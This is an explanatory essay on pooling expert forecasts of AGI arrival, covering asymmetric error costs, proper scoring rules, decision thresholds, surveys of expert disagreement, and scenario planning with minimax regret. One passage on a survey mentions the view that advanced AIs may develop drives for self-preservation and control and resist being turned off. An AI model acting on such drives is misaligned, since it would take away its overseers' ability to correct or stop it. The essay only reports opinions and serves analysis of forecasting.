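Under squared error with unbiased forecasters, the best constant to add to the weighted average of their forecasts is zero. If predicting too late is worse than predicting too early, a negative constant moves the pooled date earlier. Whether the weights also need to change depends on the shape of the distribution of the forecasters' errors.

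If the errors are jointly normal, any weighted average of them is also normal, so changing the weights changes only the mean and standard deviation of the pooled error. Since the constant can set the mean to any value, the weights matter only through their effect on the standard deviation. A smaller standard deviation is better whatever the cost ratio, so the best weights are the Bates and Granger weights, which minimize the variance.

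In the earlier two-forecaster example, the better forecaster was typically wrong by ten years. The standard deviation was 9.8 years for the best combination and 10.9 for the equal-weight average. At a cost ratio of 3, the best constant adjustment moves the best combination 6.6 years earlier, for an average cost of 12.5 units. It moves the equal-weight average just over seven years earlier, for an average cost of 13.9. The less accurate combination needs a slightly larger safety margin, but the unequal costs don't make either forecaster more valuable.

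The same argument works for other *elliptical* distributions, in which combinations of errors with equal probability density form ellipses. It can fail if each forecaster's errors are only symmetric on their own. For example, if one forecaster's errors are bell-shaped and another's are always exactly five years too early or too late, changing the weights changes the shape of the pooled error.

Monostoriné Grolmusz calculated the best weights for several cases with asymmetric quadratic loss. In one, the outcome depended on two forecasts, one of which was slightly biased in one of two equally likely states of the economy. As the ratio between the costs of positive and negative errors went from 1/9 to 9, the weights, which don't have to add up to one, stayed between 0.997 and 1.000, while the constant moved from −0.01 to −0.09. Nearly all of the adjustment was in the constant, though the small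 bias made this an easy case.

### When costs change the weights

Elliott and Timmermann show that when costs are unequal and errors are skewed, the best weights for combining forecasts can change significantly. Under these conditions, the usual finding that equal weights do better than estimated ones can also be reversed.

Consider three forecasters whose errors average zero:

- A is five years too late half the time and five years too early the other half.
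- B is two years too early nine times in ten and 18 years too late once in ten.
- C is two years too late nine times in ten and 18 years too early once in ten.

A has the lowest mean squared error, 25, compared with 36 for both B and C. In the next comparison, cost is proportional to the error, and each year of error in the less costly direction costs one unit. Each person's dates are shifted by the constant that minimizes their average cost.

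| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Cost when errors cost the same | Cost at a cost ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 36 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 36 | 2 | 2 |

At a cost ratio of 4, the best constant for A moves its dates five years earlier. A is then exactly right half the time and ten years too early the other half, for an average cost of 5. The best constant for C moves its dates two years earlier. C is then exactly right nine times in ten and 20 years too early one time in ten, for an average cost of 2. The best constant for B moves its dates two years later. B is then also exactly right nine times in ten, but it is 20 years too late one time in ten, for an average cost of 8.

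B and C are equally good under any loss function that ignores the direction of errors. At a cost ratio of 4, B's loss is four times C's, because C's occasional large errors are in the direction with the lower penalty.

Unequal costs change the best weights in a pool. If the errors of A and C are unrelated, minimizing squared error gives A 59% of the weight. At a cost ratio of 4, the pool's average cost is 2 + 3*w*, where *w* is the weight on A, so A should get no weight. If too-early years cost four times as much instead, A should get two-thirds of the weight. For a pool of B and C, minimizing squared error splits the weight equally, but at a cost ratio of 4, C should get all of it.

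Only part of C's advantage over A comes from unequal costs. C has the lower cost even when errors in both directions cost the same, because a rare 18-year error counts for less under proportional costs than under squared costs. If costs are squared in both directions, A is better until the cost ratio reaches about 3.4. Above that ratio C is better, though only slightly at first. At a ratio of 4, A's cost is 40 and C's is 38.9. So when errors are skewed, their direction alone can reverse a ranking, but the difference in cost may have to be large.

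### How much the shape of the loss matters

A more recent result suggests that the best weights are sometimes less sensitive to the loss function than this example implies. Chan and Pauwels (2023), in *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss*, compared squared error with absolute error, which is proportional loss with equal costs. They proved that, under what they call mild assumptions, both give the same best weights if the weights must add up to one. This holds for many skewed distributions as well as symmetric ones. In one illustration, the best weight on the first forecaster was 0.23 under both losses. When the weights had to add up to one half instead, it was 0.16 under absolute error and 0.11 under squared error.

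This doesn't contradict Elliott and Timmermann, since both losses Chan and Pauwels compared treat errors in either direction equally. The errors in their illustration were also barely skewed, with an absolute skewness of about 0.01, compared with about 2.7 for C's errors. The equivalence can fail when errors are as skewed as C's. For example, if A and C have unrelated errors and the pool has no constant, the best weight on A is 59% under squared error and 29% under absolute error.

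Chan and Pauwels split each forecaster's error into a part that even the best forecast would have and a part specific to that forecaster. This split helps show when unequal costs should affect the weights on AI forecasters. Any weights that add up to one leave all of the shared part in the pool's error. Suppose the shared part is skewed, but the forecasters' own errors are jointly normal and independent of it. Then the weights control only how much individual noise the pool adds, and less noise is better under all of the loss functions above, so unequal costs again change only the constant.

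Some of the skew in AI dates is probably shared in this way. AGI can't arrive in the past, but a war, a shortage of computing power or an unexpected technical obstacle could delay it by decades. Any of these would make everyone's date too early. That is a reason for everyone to consider the costs of error when choosing a planning date, but not a reason to favor one forecaster over another.

Forecasters may still make different kinds of mistakes. Someone who extrapolates recent progress could be far too early if the trend stalls, while someone who expects bottlenecks could be far too late if they never appear. If being too late is much worse, the theory might justify giving more weight to the first person, even if the second has the smaller mean squared error. The extra weight would be a precaution and wouldn't mean the first person's view was more likely to be true.

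### Why AI forecasts can't supply the weights

To use this result, an analyst has to know the distribution of each forecaster's errors, including the rare large ones. This is harder than estimating their average size, which already requires far more outcomes than long-range AI forecasts provide.

In a record of ten independent questions, there is a 35% chance that B never makes the 18-year mistake. Every B forecast in that record would be exactly two years too early, so adding two years would make the record perfect. An analyst with a cost ratio of 4 would then give B all the weight, even though B is the worst of the three for this purpose. With 30 questions, the chance that the record contains no 18-year mistake falls to 4%.

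Elliott and Timmermann proposed ways to estimate the weights and tested them in simulations and on inflation forecasts. Inflation figures come out regularly, so such methods have plenty of data.

Later applications also come from fields with many observed outcomes. Van Eijk, in *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting*, combined analysts' revenue forecasts for technology companies such as Apple and Nvidia, in tests that included 24 rounds per company. Two measures of success were the *hit rate*, the share of cases in which a method correctly predicted whether revenue would beat the analysts' average, and the *win rate*, the share in which its forecast was closer to actual revenue than that average was. Methods designed around these measures did better than equal weights and ordinary linear combinations.

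In a separately published part of this work, van Eijk and Ghosh allowed the errors to be skewed and have fat tails. Their model based on the asymmetric Laplace distribution, which corresponds to lin-lin loss, did better on both measures than a model that assumed normal errors. But they estimated the asymmetry from the data instead of setting it from a user's costs, so their method predicts the most likely revenue. Their result is decent evidence that modeling skewed errors can improve a pool, but it doesn't test whether a planner with unequal costs would benefit from different weights.

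For AI timelines, the percentile rule is the part of the theory that people can use now, because it requires a pooled distribution and a cost ratio but no record of past AGI arrivals. The planning date will still be wrong if the distribution is wrong, and the distribution's early tail is the hardest part to check. Adjusting the weights for unequal costs would also require a reliable estimate of each forecaster's rare mistakes.

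### Whether economists already include costs

If forecasters routinely build unequal costs into their numbers, their errors should lean in one direction. Wang and colleagues cite work by Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann showing that the usual properties of a good forecast under squared error, such as errors that average zero, don't generally hold under other loss functions. A persistent bias therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational, because it may be deliberate.

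Some economic forecasts seem to reflect unequal costs of error. Monostoriné Grolmusz describes a 2008 study in which Graham Elliott and colleagues examined two American surveys and found that close to 30% of individual forecasts of output growth were biased at the 5% significance level. On average, forecasters were more likely to predict too little growth than too much, which would make sense if they considered an overestimate the worse mistake. Academics treated the two errors almost equally, and economists in banking and industry less so.

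Other evidence is harder to explain this way. Jonas Dovern and Nils Jannsen studied growth forecasts for 19 advanced economies from 1990 to 2013 and found that they were too high on average. The overestimates were largest for recessions, and forecasts for expansions were unbiased. Forecasters who failed to see recessions coming would produce this pattern even if they considered overestimating and underestimating growth equally bad.

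Forecasters may also respond to their own incentives instead of their readers' costs. In a study of recommendations for two large companies' shares, Monostoriné Grolmusz found that analysts were in most cases more willing to issue a mistaken "buy" than a mistaken "sell". This fits researchers' common claim that the profession rewards optimism. An investor who lost money on the shares would not want that preference built into the forecast.

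The costs a forecaster had in mind are difficult to work out afterward. In 2005, Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Timmermann proposed a way to estimate the cost ratio from a record of forecasts and outcomes. But Monostoriné Grolmusz, Róbert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe showed that loss functions with completely different asymmetries can fit the same record equally well. The method works only if the cost depends solely on the size and direction of the error.

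That assumption is doubtful for AI. A forecast that is five years too late could do much more harm if AGI arrives in 2030, when few institutions are ready, than if it arrives in 2060. So even a long record of published dates might not show how much of each date was belief and how much was precaution.

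## The case for pooling beliefs first and counting costs in the decision

Farmers who rely on monsoon rains need to know when the rains will start so they can decide when to plant and how much to invest. A farmer who can afford to replant after a false start can take a risk that would ruin a poorer neighbor. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a forecaster can't prescribe the best action when farmers' circumstances differ so much, and they set out how to design forecasts that help each farmer decide.

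The same approach to AI would separate the forecast from the decision. Forecasters would report what they believe, an analyst would pool their distributions and publish the result, and each user would apply their own costs to decide what to do. If someone invented a cheaper safeguard, the user could redo a short calculation with the same forecast.

Keeping the costs of errors out of forecasts also makes the forecasts easier to check. Events that a panel gives a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time. If a panel deliberately raises its probabilities as a precaution, it will fail this test, and readers can't tell how much of the error comes from mistaken beliefs.

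### Scores that reward honest reports

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one example. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects an average penalty of:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

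The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The logarithmic score is ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Its expected value is also best at *q* = *p*, the only point where its slope, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between the report *q* and the outcome, a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% expects to lose 0.2(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*, or 0.2 + 0.6*q*. This is smallest when *q* is 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0% instead of 20%.

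To score a forecast that gives a distribution of dates, an organizer can add up the Brier penalties for "AI will have arrived by the end of year X" over every year up to some cutoff. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty for each year by reporting their real probability, so doing this every year also minimizes their expected total.

None of these formulas includes the user's costs, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has the same reason to be honest whether the user is a ministry or an investor.

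But some forecasters also want to influence what readers do, and the Brier score does little to stop them from misreporting their beliefs. Someone who believes the chance of a catastrophe is 2% but reports 10% adds only 0.08², or 0.0064, to their expected penalty. Anyone who badly wants a new safety law might accept that penalty. Scores deter misreporting even less for events decades away, and nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. Proper scoring therefore supports honesty best on short-term questions, while a panel forecasting long-term ones relies mostly on its members' goodwill and reputations.

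### When protection is worth its price

Once the pooled probability is published, the simplest decision is whether to buy protection. Suppose that protection costs *C* and averts a loss of *L* if the event happens. A user who buys it pays *C* either way. A user who doesn't buy it loses *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. Protection is worth buying when:

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

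*L* is the loss that the protection prevents, which may be less than the whole loss. If a safeguard costs 1% of the damage from an accident but works only half the time, the threshold is 2%. The percentile rule for planning dates applies the same reasoning to each year, with *b*/(*a* + *b*) as the threshold.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Suppose a ministry and a company both accept this number, and each must decide now whether to buy protection against arrival by that date:

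| User | Cost of protection | Loss averted | Threshold | Average loss without protection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | $2 million | $50 million | 4% | $10 million | Buy |
| Company | $4 million | $10 million | 40% | $2 million | Don't buy |

The same forecast correctly leads the ministry to buy and the company not to. If the panel had raised its answer to 45% out of worry that the ministry would be unprepared, the ministry would still have bought, but the company would have spent $4 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million.

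### Counting the same cost twice

A shifted forecast can harm the user it was meant to protect. Suppose a panel's honest forecast for the arrival of AGI is a normal distribution with a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years. The panel and the user agree that planning for too late a date is three times as bad as planning for too early a date, so the best planning date is the 25th percentile, 2043.

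As a precaution, the panel shifts its whole distribution seven years earlier and publishes a median of 2043. The user assumes the published distribution is what the panel believes and plans for its 25th percentile, which is 2037.

| How often the costs are counted | Planning date | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2050 | 16.0 |
| Once | 2043 | 12.7 |
| Twice | 2037 | 15.1 |

Counting the costs twice loses about three-quarters of the benefit of counting them once. The user ends up with the plan suited to a cost ratio of about ten.

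An expert who fears being mocked for a false alarm may instead name a later date than they believe, which cancels some of the user's own precaution. A panel may contain both kinds of expert, along with others who report what they think. The user then can't correct the pool without knowing who shifted their answer and by how much.

### Working out what forecasters fear

In principle, a long record of forecasts and outcomes can reveal how forecasters have shaded their answers. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) tried this in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, using forecasts of G7 government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They reasoned that if the loss is proportional to the error, the best forecast is a percentile of the forecaster's probability distribution, and the share of outcomes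 that fall below the forecasts shows which percentile it is.

The IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States predicted too large a deficit in 15 or 17 years out of 20. If that was deliberate, the IMF must have considered it worse to predict too small a deficit. Fifteen overestimates and five underestimates imply that it considered an underestimate 3 times as bad as an overestimate (15/5), while seventeen and three imply 5.7 times as bad (17/3).

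Elliott and his co-authors also tested whether the forecasters had used the information available to them, such as the previous year's error. They rejected the forecasts' rationality in 36 tests when they assumed that both kinds of error cost the same, but in only seven when they allowed the costs to differ.

The researchers urged caution because 20 outcomes are very few for estimating a cost ratio. If five of 20 errors are underestimates, the true long-run share of underestimates could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the cost ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16. Halving the uncertainty in the share would take 80 outcomes.

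Monostoriné Grolmusz repeated the analysis with data from 1980 to 2017 and found much less asymmetry. Using the same kind of loss function, she rejected equal costs in 10% of tests, compared with 46% in the version Elliott and his co-authors published in 2005. For Japan, her estimates implied opposite asymmetries for current-year and year-ahead forecasts. The samples covered different years, so this doesn't show that the original estimates were wrong. According to *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, a 2020 study by Demetrescu and colleagues largely supported the original conclusions and found that the European Commission's implied costs had become more equal over time. An estimate from old forecasts may not describe how the same institution shades its forecasts today.

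### Why the same record fits different costs

A longer record would not solve the problem Monostoriné Grolmusz, Lieli and Stinchcombe raised, that very different costs can fit the same forecasts. Suppose three forecasters share the same beliefs about how many years away AGI is. One measures the cost of an error in years, another uses the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual waiting times, and the third uses the difference between their squares. Rescaling the dates doesn't change which one is the median, as long as later dates still get higher numbers, so all three minimize their average cost by reporting the median, and their records are identical.

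If AGI turns out to be ten years away, they disagree about which five-year error is worse:

| How the forecaster measures cost | Forecast of 5 years | Forecast of 15 years | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Logarithms | 0.69 | 0.41 | Too early |
| Squares | 75 | 125 | Too late |

Assuming that only an error's size and direction matter rules out the last two forecasters. Monostoriné Grolmusz argues that anyone using the method must justify that assumption for their particular case.

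*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that standard tests also have little ability to distinguish irrational forecasters from rational ones whose errors have unequal costs. But a user with enough past outcomes could correct the forecasts without knowing why they are biased. If the true value has fallen below the forecast 75% of the time, and the pattern is stable, the user can treat the next forecast as a 75th percentile. There is no such record of outcomes for AGI, so it is better to ask forecasters directly for several percentiles and tell them not to include a safety margin.

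### When separation makes no difference

If the user's costs are known and the pooled distribution is complete and correct, the panel and the user would do the same calculation and reach the same date, so it doesn't matter which of them applies the costs.

Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, cite a result by Mark Machina and Clive Granger that, under certain conditions, a single number can lead to the same decision as the full distribution. That number depends on what the user values, so the ministry and the company would need different numbers rather than one published date.

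The choice matters when a panel publishes only a point forecast. A user with a cost ratio of 3 needs the 25th percentile, which can't be worked out from a median of 2050 alone. For a normal distribution, it is 2047 if the standard deviation is five years and 2037 if it is 20. If the panel is advising only one client and can report only one date, it should report the date that suits that client's costs and say so. For a wider audience, five or six percentiles would take little more space and serve far more people.

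### Why a wrong pool can still give the right advice

The two approaches can also differ when the pooled distribution is wrong. How much this matters depends on the user's threshold. Tammet and colleagues showed this with a simulated decision about whether to review a possibly faulty answer. A review costs a fraction *c* of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above *c*.

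One test compared several pooling rules on two sources with independent evidence, where multiplying the odds gives the correct probability. When *c* was 0.5, which puts the threshold for action at 50%, averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds and multiplying odds all led to the same cost. These rules always put the pooled probability on the same side of 50%, so they lead to the same action.

At a threshold of 0.2, averaging probabilities led to an excess loss of 0.182 per decision, about 10% more than the minimum of 0.165 from using the correct probability. Excess loss is the loss beyond what someone with perfect foresight would incur, on a scale where releasing a faulty answer is a loss of 1.

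For example, suppose two sources start from 50%, find independent evidence and report probabilities of 30% and 20%. Their average is 25%, but the correct combined probability is 9.7%. A user with a threshold of 50% would decline the review either way. A user with a threshold of 20% would pay for the review after seeing the average, even though the expected loss from skipping it is less than half its price.

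The correct probability gave the lowest average cost at every threshold. This is a strong argument for separating beliefs from costs, because users can then share a forecast without agreeing about costs. But the argument holds only if the pooled probability is correct, and nobody can confirm that for a forecast of AGI.

Users can at least check whether the choice of pool affects their decision, because it does so only when their threshold for acting lies between the two results. For the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction from AI, the linear pool was 1.69% and the log-odds pool 1.07%. With either pool, someone whose threshold is 0.1% should act and someone whose threshold is 10% should not.

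### Training the pool on the decision's cost

If a pool can't be right everywhere, an analyst with enough past outcomes could choose weights that make it most accurate where the decision is sensitive to errors. This is the best remaining argument for building costs into the forecast.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows in a general setting that fitting the model first and deciding afterward is better when the model can represent the truth and there is enough data. This holds for the whole distribution of *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best possible decision. When the model can't represent the truth, fitting it to the decision's cost is better. Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, found that fitting first can still be better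 when the model is only slightly wrong.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on stock control in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*. They used a linear pool of four forecasting methods to predict sales of 28,903 Walmart product series and demand for 5,000 spare parts from Britain's Royal Air Force. They compared equal weights, weights trained on a proper score, and weights trained on the cost of holding too much or too little stock. The cost ratio here is the cost of being one item short divided by the cost of holding one item too many.

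| Data | Cost ratio | Equal weights | Trained on the score | Trained on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 4 | 65.62 | 65.49 | 65.15 |
| Walmart | 9 | 93.94 | 93.88 | 92.29 |
| Walmart | 19 | 124.55 | 124.86 | 121.61 |
| RAF | 4 | 35.49 | 36.20 | 32.22 |
| RAF | 9 | 73.13 | 73.84 | 72.40 |
| RAF | 19 | 132.67 | 132.51 | 135.89 |

On the Walmart data, training on cost saved between 0.7% and 2.4% compared with equal weights. On the RAF data, it saved 9% at a ratio of 4 but cost 2.4% more than equal weights at a ratio of 19. The RAF weights came from only six months of outcomes per part, which provide very little information about the 95th percentile of demand, the right stock level at a ratio of 19.

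Training the pool to cut costs also made its forecast less useful to other people. At a ratio of 19 on the Walmart data, the cost-trained pool's distribution had a prediction error 48% higher than the equal-weight pool's. That may not matter to a shop that only needs to know how much to order, but a published forecast has to be useful to people with other thresholds.

One compromise is to train the pooling weights on both cost and accuracy. Stratigakos, Pineda and Morales (2025), in *Decision-focused linear pooling for probabilistic forecast combination*, tried this on solar power trading and on scheduling a power grid with wind generation. Combining the two goals consistently led to better decisions and also improved the forecasts.

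Long-range AI forecasts have no outcomes to train on. Training on cost could still help with short-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a dangerous-capability test within six months, if the same decision comes up often enough.

An organizer who doesn't know each user's exact costs can still choose a score that reflects the kind of decisions users face. Tammet and colleagues explain that a proper score for a yes-or-no question amounts to adding up the costs of wrong decisions at every threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights a threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as a 50% threshold.

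An organizer could put most of the weight on thresholds between 0.1% and 10%, where many decisions about catastrophic risk might fall, and a little on every other threshold. Forecasters would still do best by reporting what they believe, but errors in small probabilities would count for more.

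## The case against a single pooled number

Every method so far produces one probability or one distribution of dates. Some researchers would keep the forecasts separate instead. They argue that the forecasters have different technologies in mind, or that nobody has good grounds for any of the numbers, and they look for plans that would work acceptably whichever forecaster turned out to be right.

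### Two pictures of AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the study. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four short texts about AI, and rated the statements again.

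The answers tended to fall into two patterns, which Field calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. They generally wanted AGI sooner. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

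Averages hide this pattern. When asked whether people overstate the catastrophic risks, respondents averaged 3.13, close to the neutral 3, but safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The evidence for this is thin, because familiarity with one of that literature's central terms correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. If Field is right, that is a reason to give informed people more weight, which is still a form of pooling.

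The survey is also only weak evidence that forecasters split into two separate groups. Answers would correlate in the same way even if people were spread evenly between the two extremes, and Field didn't ask for probabilities or dates.

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes some of their reasons. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

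Pooling the two estimates linearly gives 10%, and pooling their log-odds gives 1.7%. A reader might take a 10% risk to mean that AI is like a dangerous industry that regulators can inspect and gradually make safer. The skeptics expect something far less dangerous, while people who see AI as an uncontrollable agent doubt that anyone could correct it after a serious failure.

Compromise between the camps' policies can go wrong too, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that it is unlikely to work. Limiting powerful AI to a few organizations might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is an ordinary technology, the limits would concentrate power and weaken everyone else's defenses. Releasing models openly would spread power and strengthen those defenses, but could make a superintelligence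 harder to contain. A government that restricted half of the developers might concentrate power and still fail to contain a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly.

All this is a good reason not to publish an average alone, but it is a weaker objection to a linear pool of whole distributions, which keeps both camps' expectations visible and lets a planner prepare for each.

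### Numbers without base rates or models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the probabilities themselves. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a reliable model. Scientists can do some of both for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how quickly frequency falls with size, and physics and nuclear test data indicate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Extinction from AI has no comparable past events and no accepted model, which leaves a forecaster's track record as the only reason to believe them.

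The essay uses a thought experiment to explain why track records can't help with very small risks. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. By the essay's estimate, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

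Those numbers are so large partly because one forecaster may get easier questions than the other. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if the true probabilities were spread evenly below 1%. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, but a large tournament on unlikely events could identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks.

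Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with governments, which they think shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They don't mind companies using risk forecasts, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones, on which forecasters can build a record. They doubt that pooling improves forecasts of catastrophe, since the forecasters may share the same biases. They think governments should instead choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In the 2025 essay they add that even the direction of a policy's effect is uncertain, because a restriction might increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

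A reader of the 2024 essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions do more harm than good, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't follow from the lack of evidence.

### Carrying a range of probabilities

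The simplest alternative to pooling is to keep the lowest and highest credible forecasts and work out the best decision for each. An option's expected loss changes linearly with the probability, so an option with the lowest expected loss at both ends of the range also has the lowest in between. If the best option differs between the two ends, the disagreement matters to the decision.

Lohn would also ask experts how much they don't know. Each expert would divide their confidence into three shares that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). The *belief* in a catastrophe is *C*. Its *plausibility* is 1 − *N*, or everything the evidence hasn't ruled out.

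Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star, and its plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The general formula is *C*/(*C* + *N*), so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability:

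| *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Lohn also shows that two groups with estimates of 25% and 0.1% could agree exactly on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

Someone still has to combine the experts' answers, and the rules for combining them conflict. For example, two independent experts might be 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remainder to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If they instead say they don't know about the remainder, both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming,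 and warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability. His questions are probably more useful for finding out why experts disagree than for producing a range to plan with.

### Planning for scenarios

Scenario planning starts from a few possible futures, not from estimates of how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues compare it to defense planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, especially those nobody has prepared for.

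They describe three views of AI that could each supply a scenario:

- More computing power and modest improvements to existing methods produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- AGI requires new ideas and arrives in the 2030s or 2040s, or perhaps after 2050.
- Capable AI may come soon, but slow adoption delays economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

The planner then checks each action against every scenario. Technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems and the monitoring of trends are useful in all three. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense if there is time to react. A government can begin the generally useful work now and decide in advance what evidence would make it reconsider the rest, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half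 of AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly advises planning for a broad range of dates.

Sarma and colleagues caution against making such signs automatic triggers. AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none changed policy dramatically on its own. If AGI arrives in the next few years, there may also be too little time to watch for signs and then respond.

### Minimax regret

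*Minimax regret* gives scenario planning a rule for choosing when different options are best in different scenarios, and it needs no probabilities. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse its outcome is than the best option's. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose that preparing costs 10 in every world, while waiting costs 100 if AI comes early and nothing otherwise:

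| Option | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Minimax regret favors preparing outright. Expected cost favors it only if the chance of early arrival is above 10%, by the threshold rule.

When a planner can prepare partway, minimizing the maximum regret leads to a hedge. Suppose that doing a share *x* of the preparation costs 10*x* and prevents the same share of a loss of 100 if AI comes early. The regret is then 90(1 − *x*) if AI comes early and 10*x* if it comes late. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 0.9, so the planner should do nine-tenths of the preparation. Minimizing expected cost would instead mean preparing fully above a 10% chance of early AI and not at all below it, so a small change in a forecast near 10% could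 reverse the plan. Two opposed camps may find a hedge easier to agree on, because neither has to adopt the other's probability.

### Probabilities by another name

Minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, doesn't require a probability, but its choices can match those of someone who has one. Suppose preparing costs *C* whenever AI comes, while waiting costs *L* if AI comes early and nothing otherwise. When the choice is all or nothing, the largest regret is *C* for preparing and *L* − *C* for waiting. The rule therefore favors preparing whenever *C* is less than half of *L*, as would someone who gave early arrival a 50% chance and minimized expected cost. If *C* is 10 and *L* is 100, the rule favors preparing even when everyone agrees that the chance of early arrival is 1%, which makes the average cost of waiting only 1.

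The result also depends on which worlds the planner includes. Suppose the planner adds one in which preparing backfires, perhaps because strict rules leave one company in control of AI, so that preparing costs 200 and waiting costs nothing. The largest regret from preparing is now 200, against 90 from waiting, so the minimax regret rule switches to waiting, however unlikely the new world is. Expected cost weights the new world by its probability. With a 20% chance of early arrival and a 1% chance of backfiring, preparing still has the lower expected cost, at 11.9 against 20 for waiting.

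An option the planner rejects can still change the choice between the others. In the two original worlds, suppose the planner could also dismantle existing safeguards, which would save 100 if AI comes late and cost 300 if it comes early. This option's largest regret is 290, so the rule rejects it. But the missed saving raises the largest regret to 110 for preparing and 100 for waiting, so the rule now selects waiting instead of preparing.

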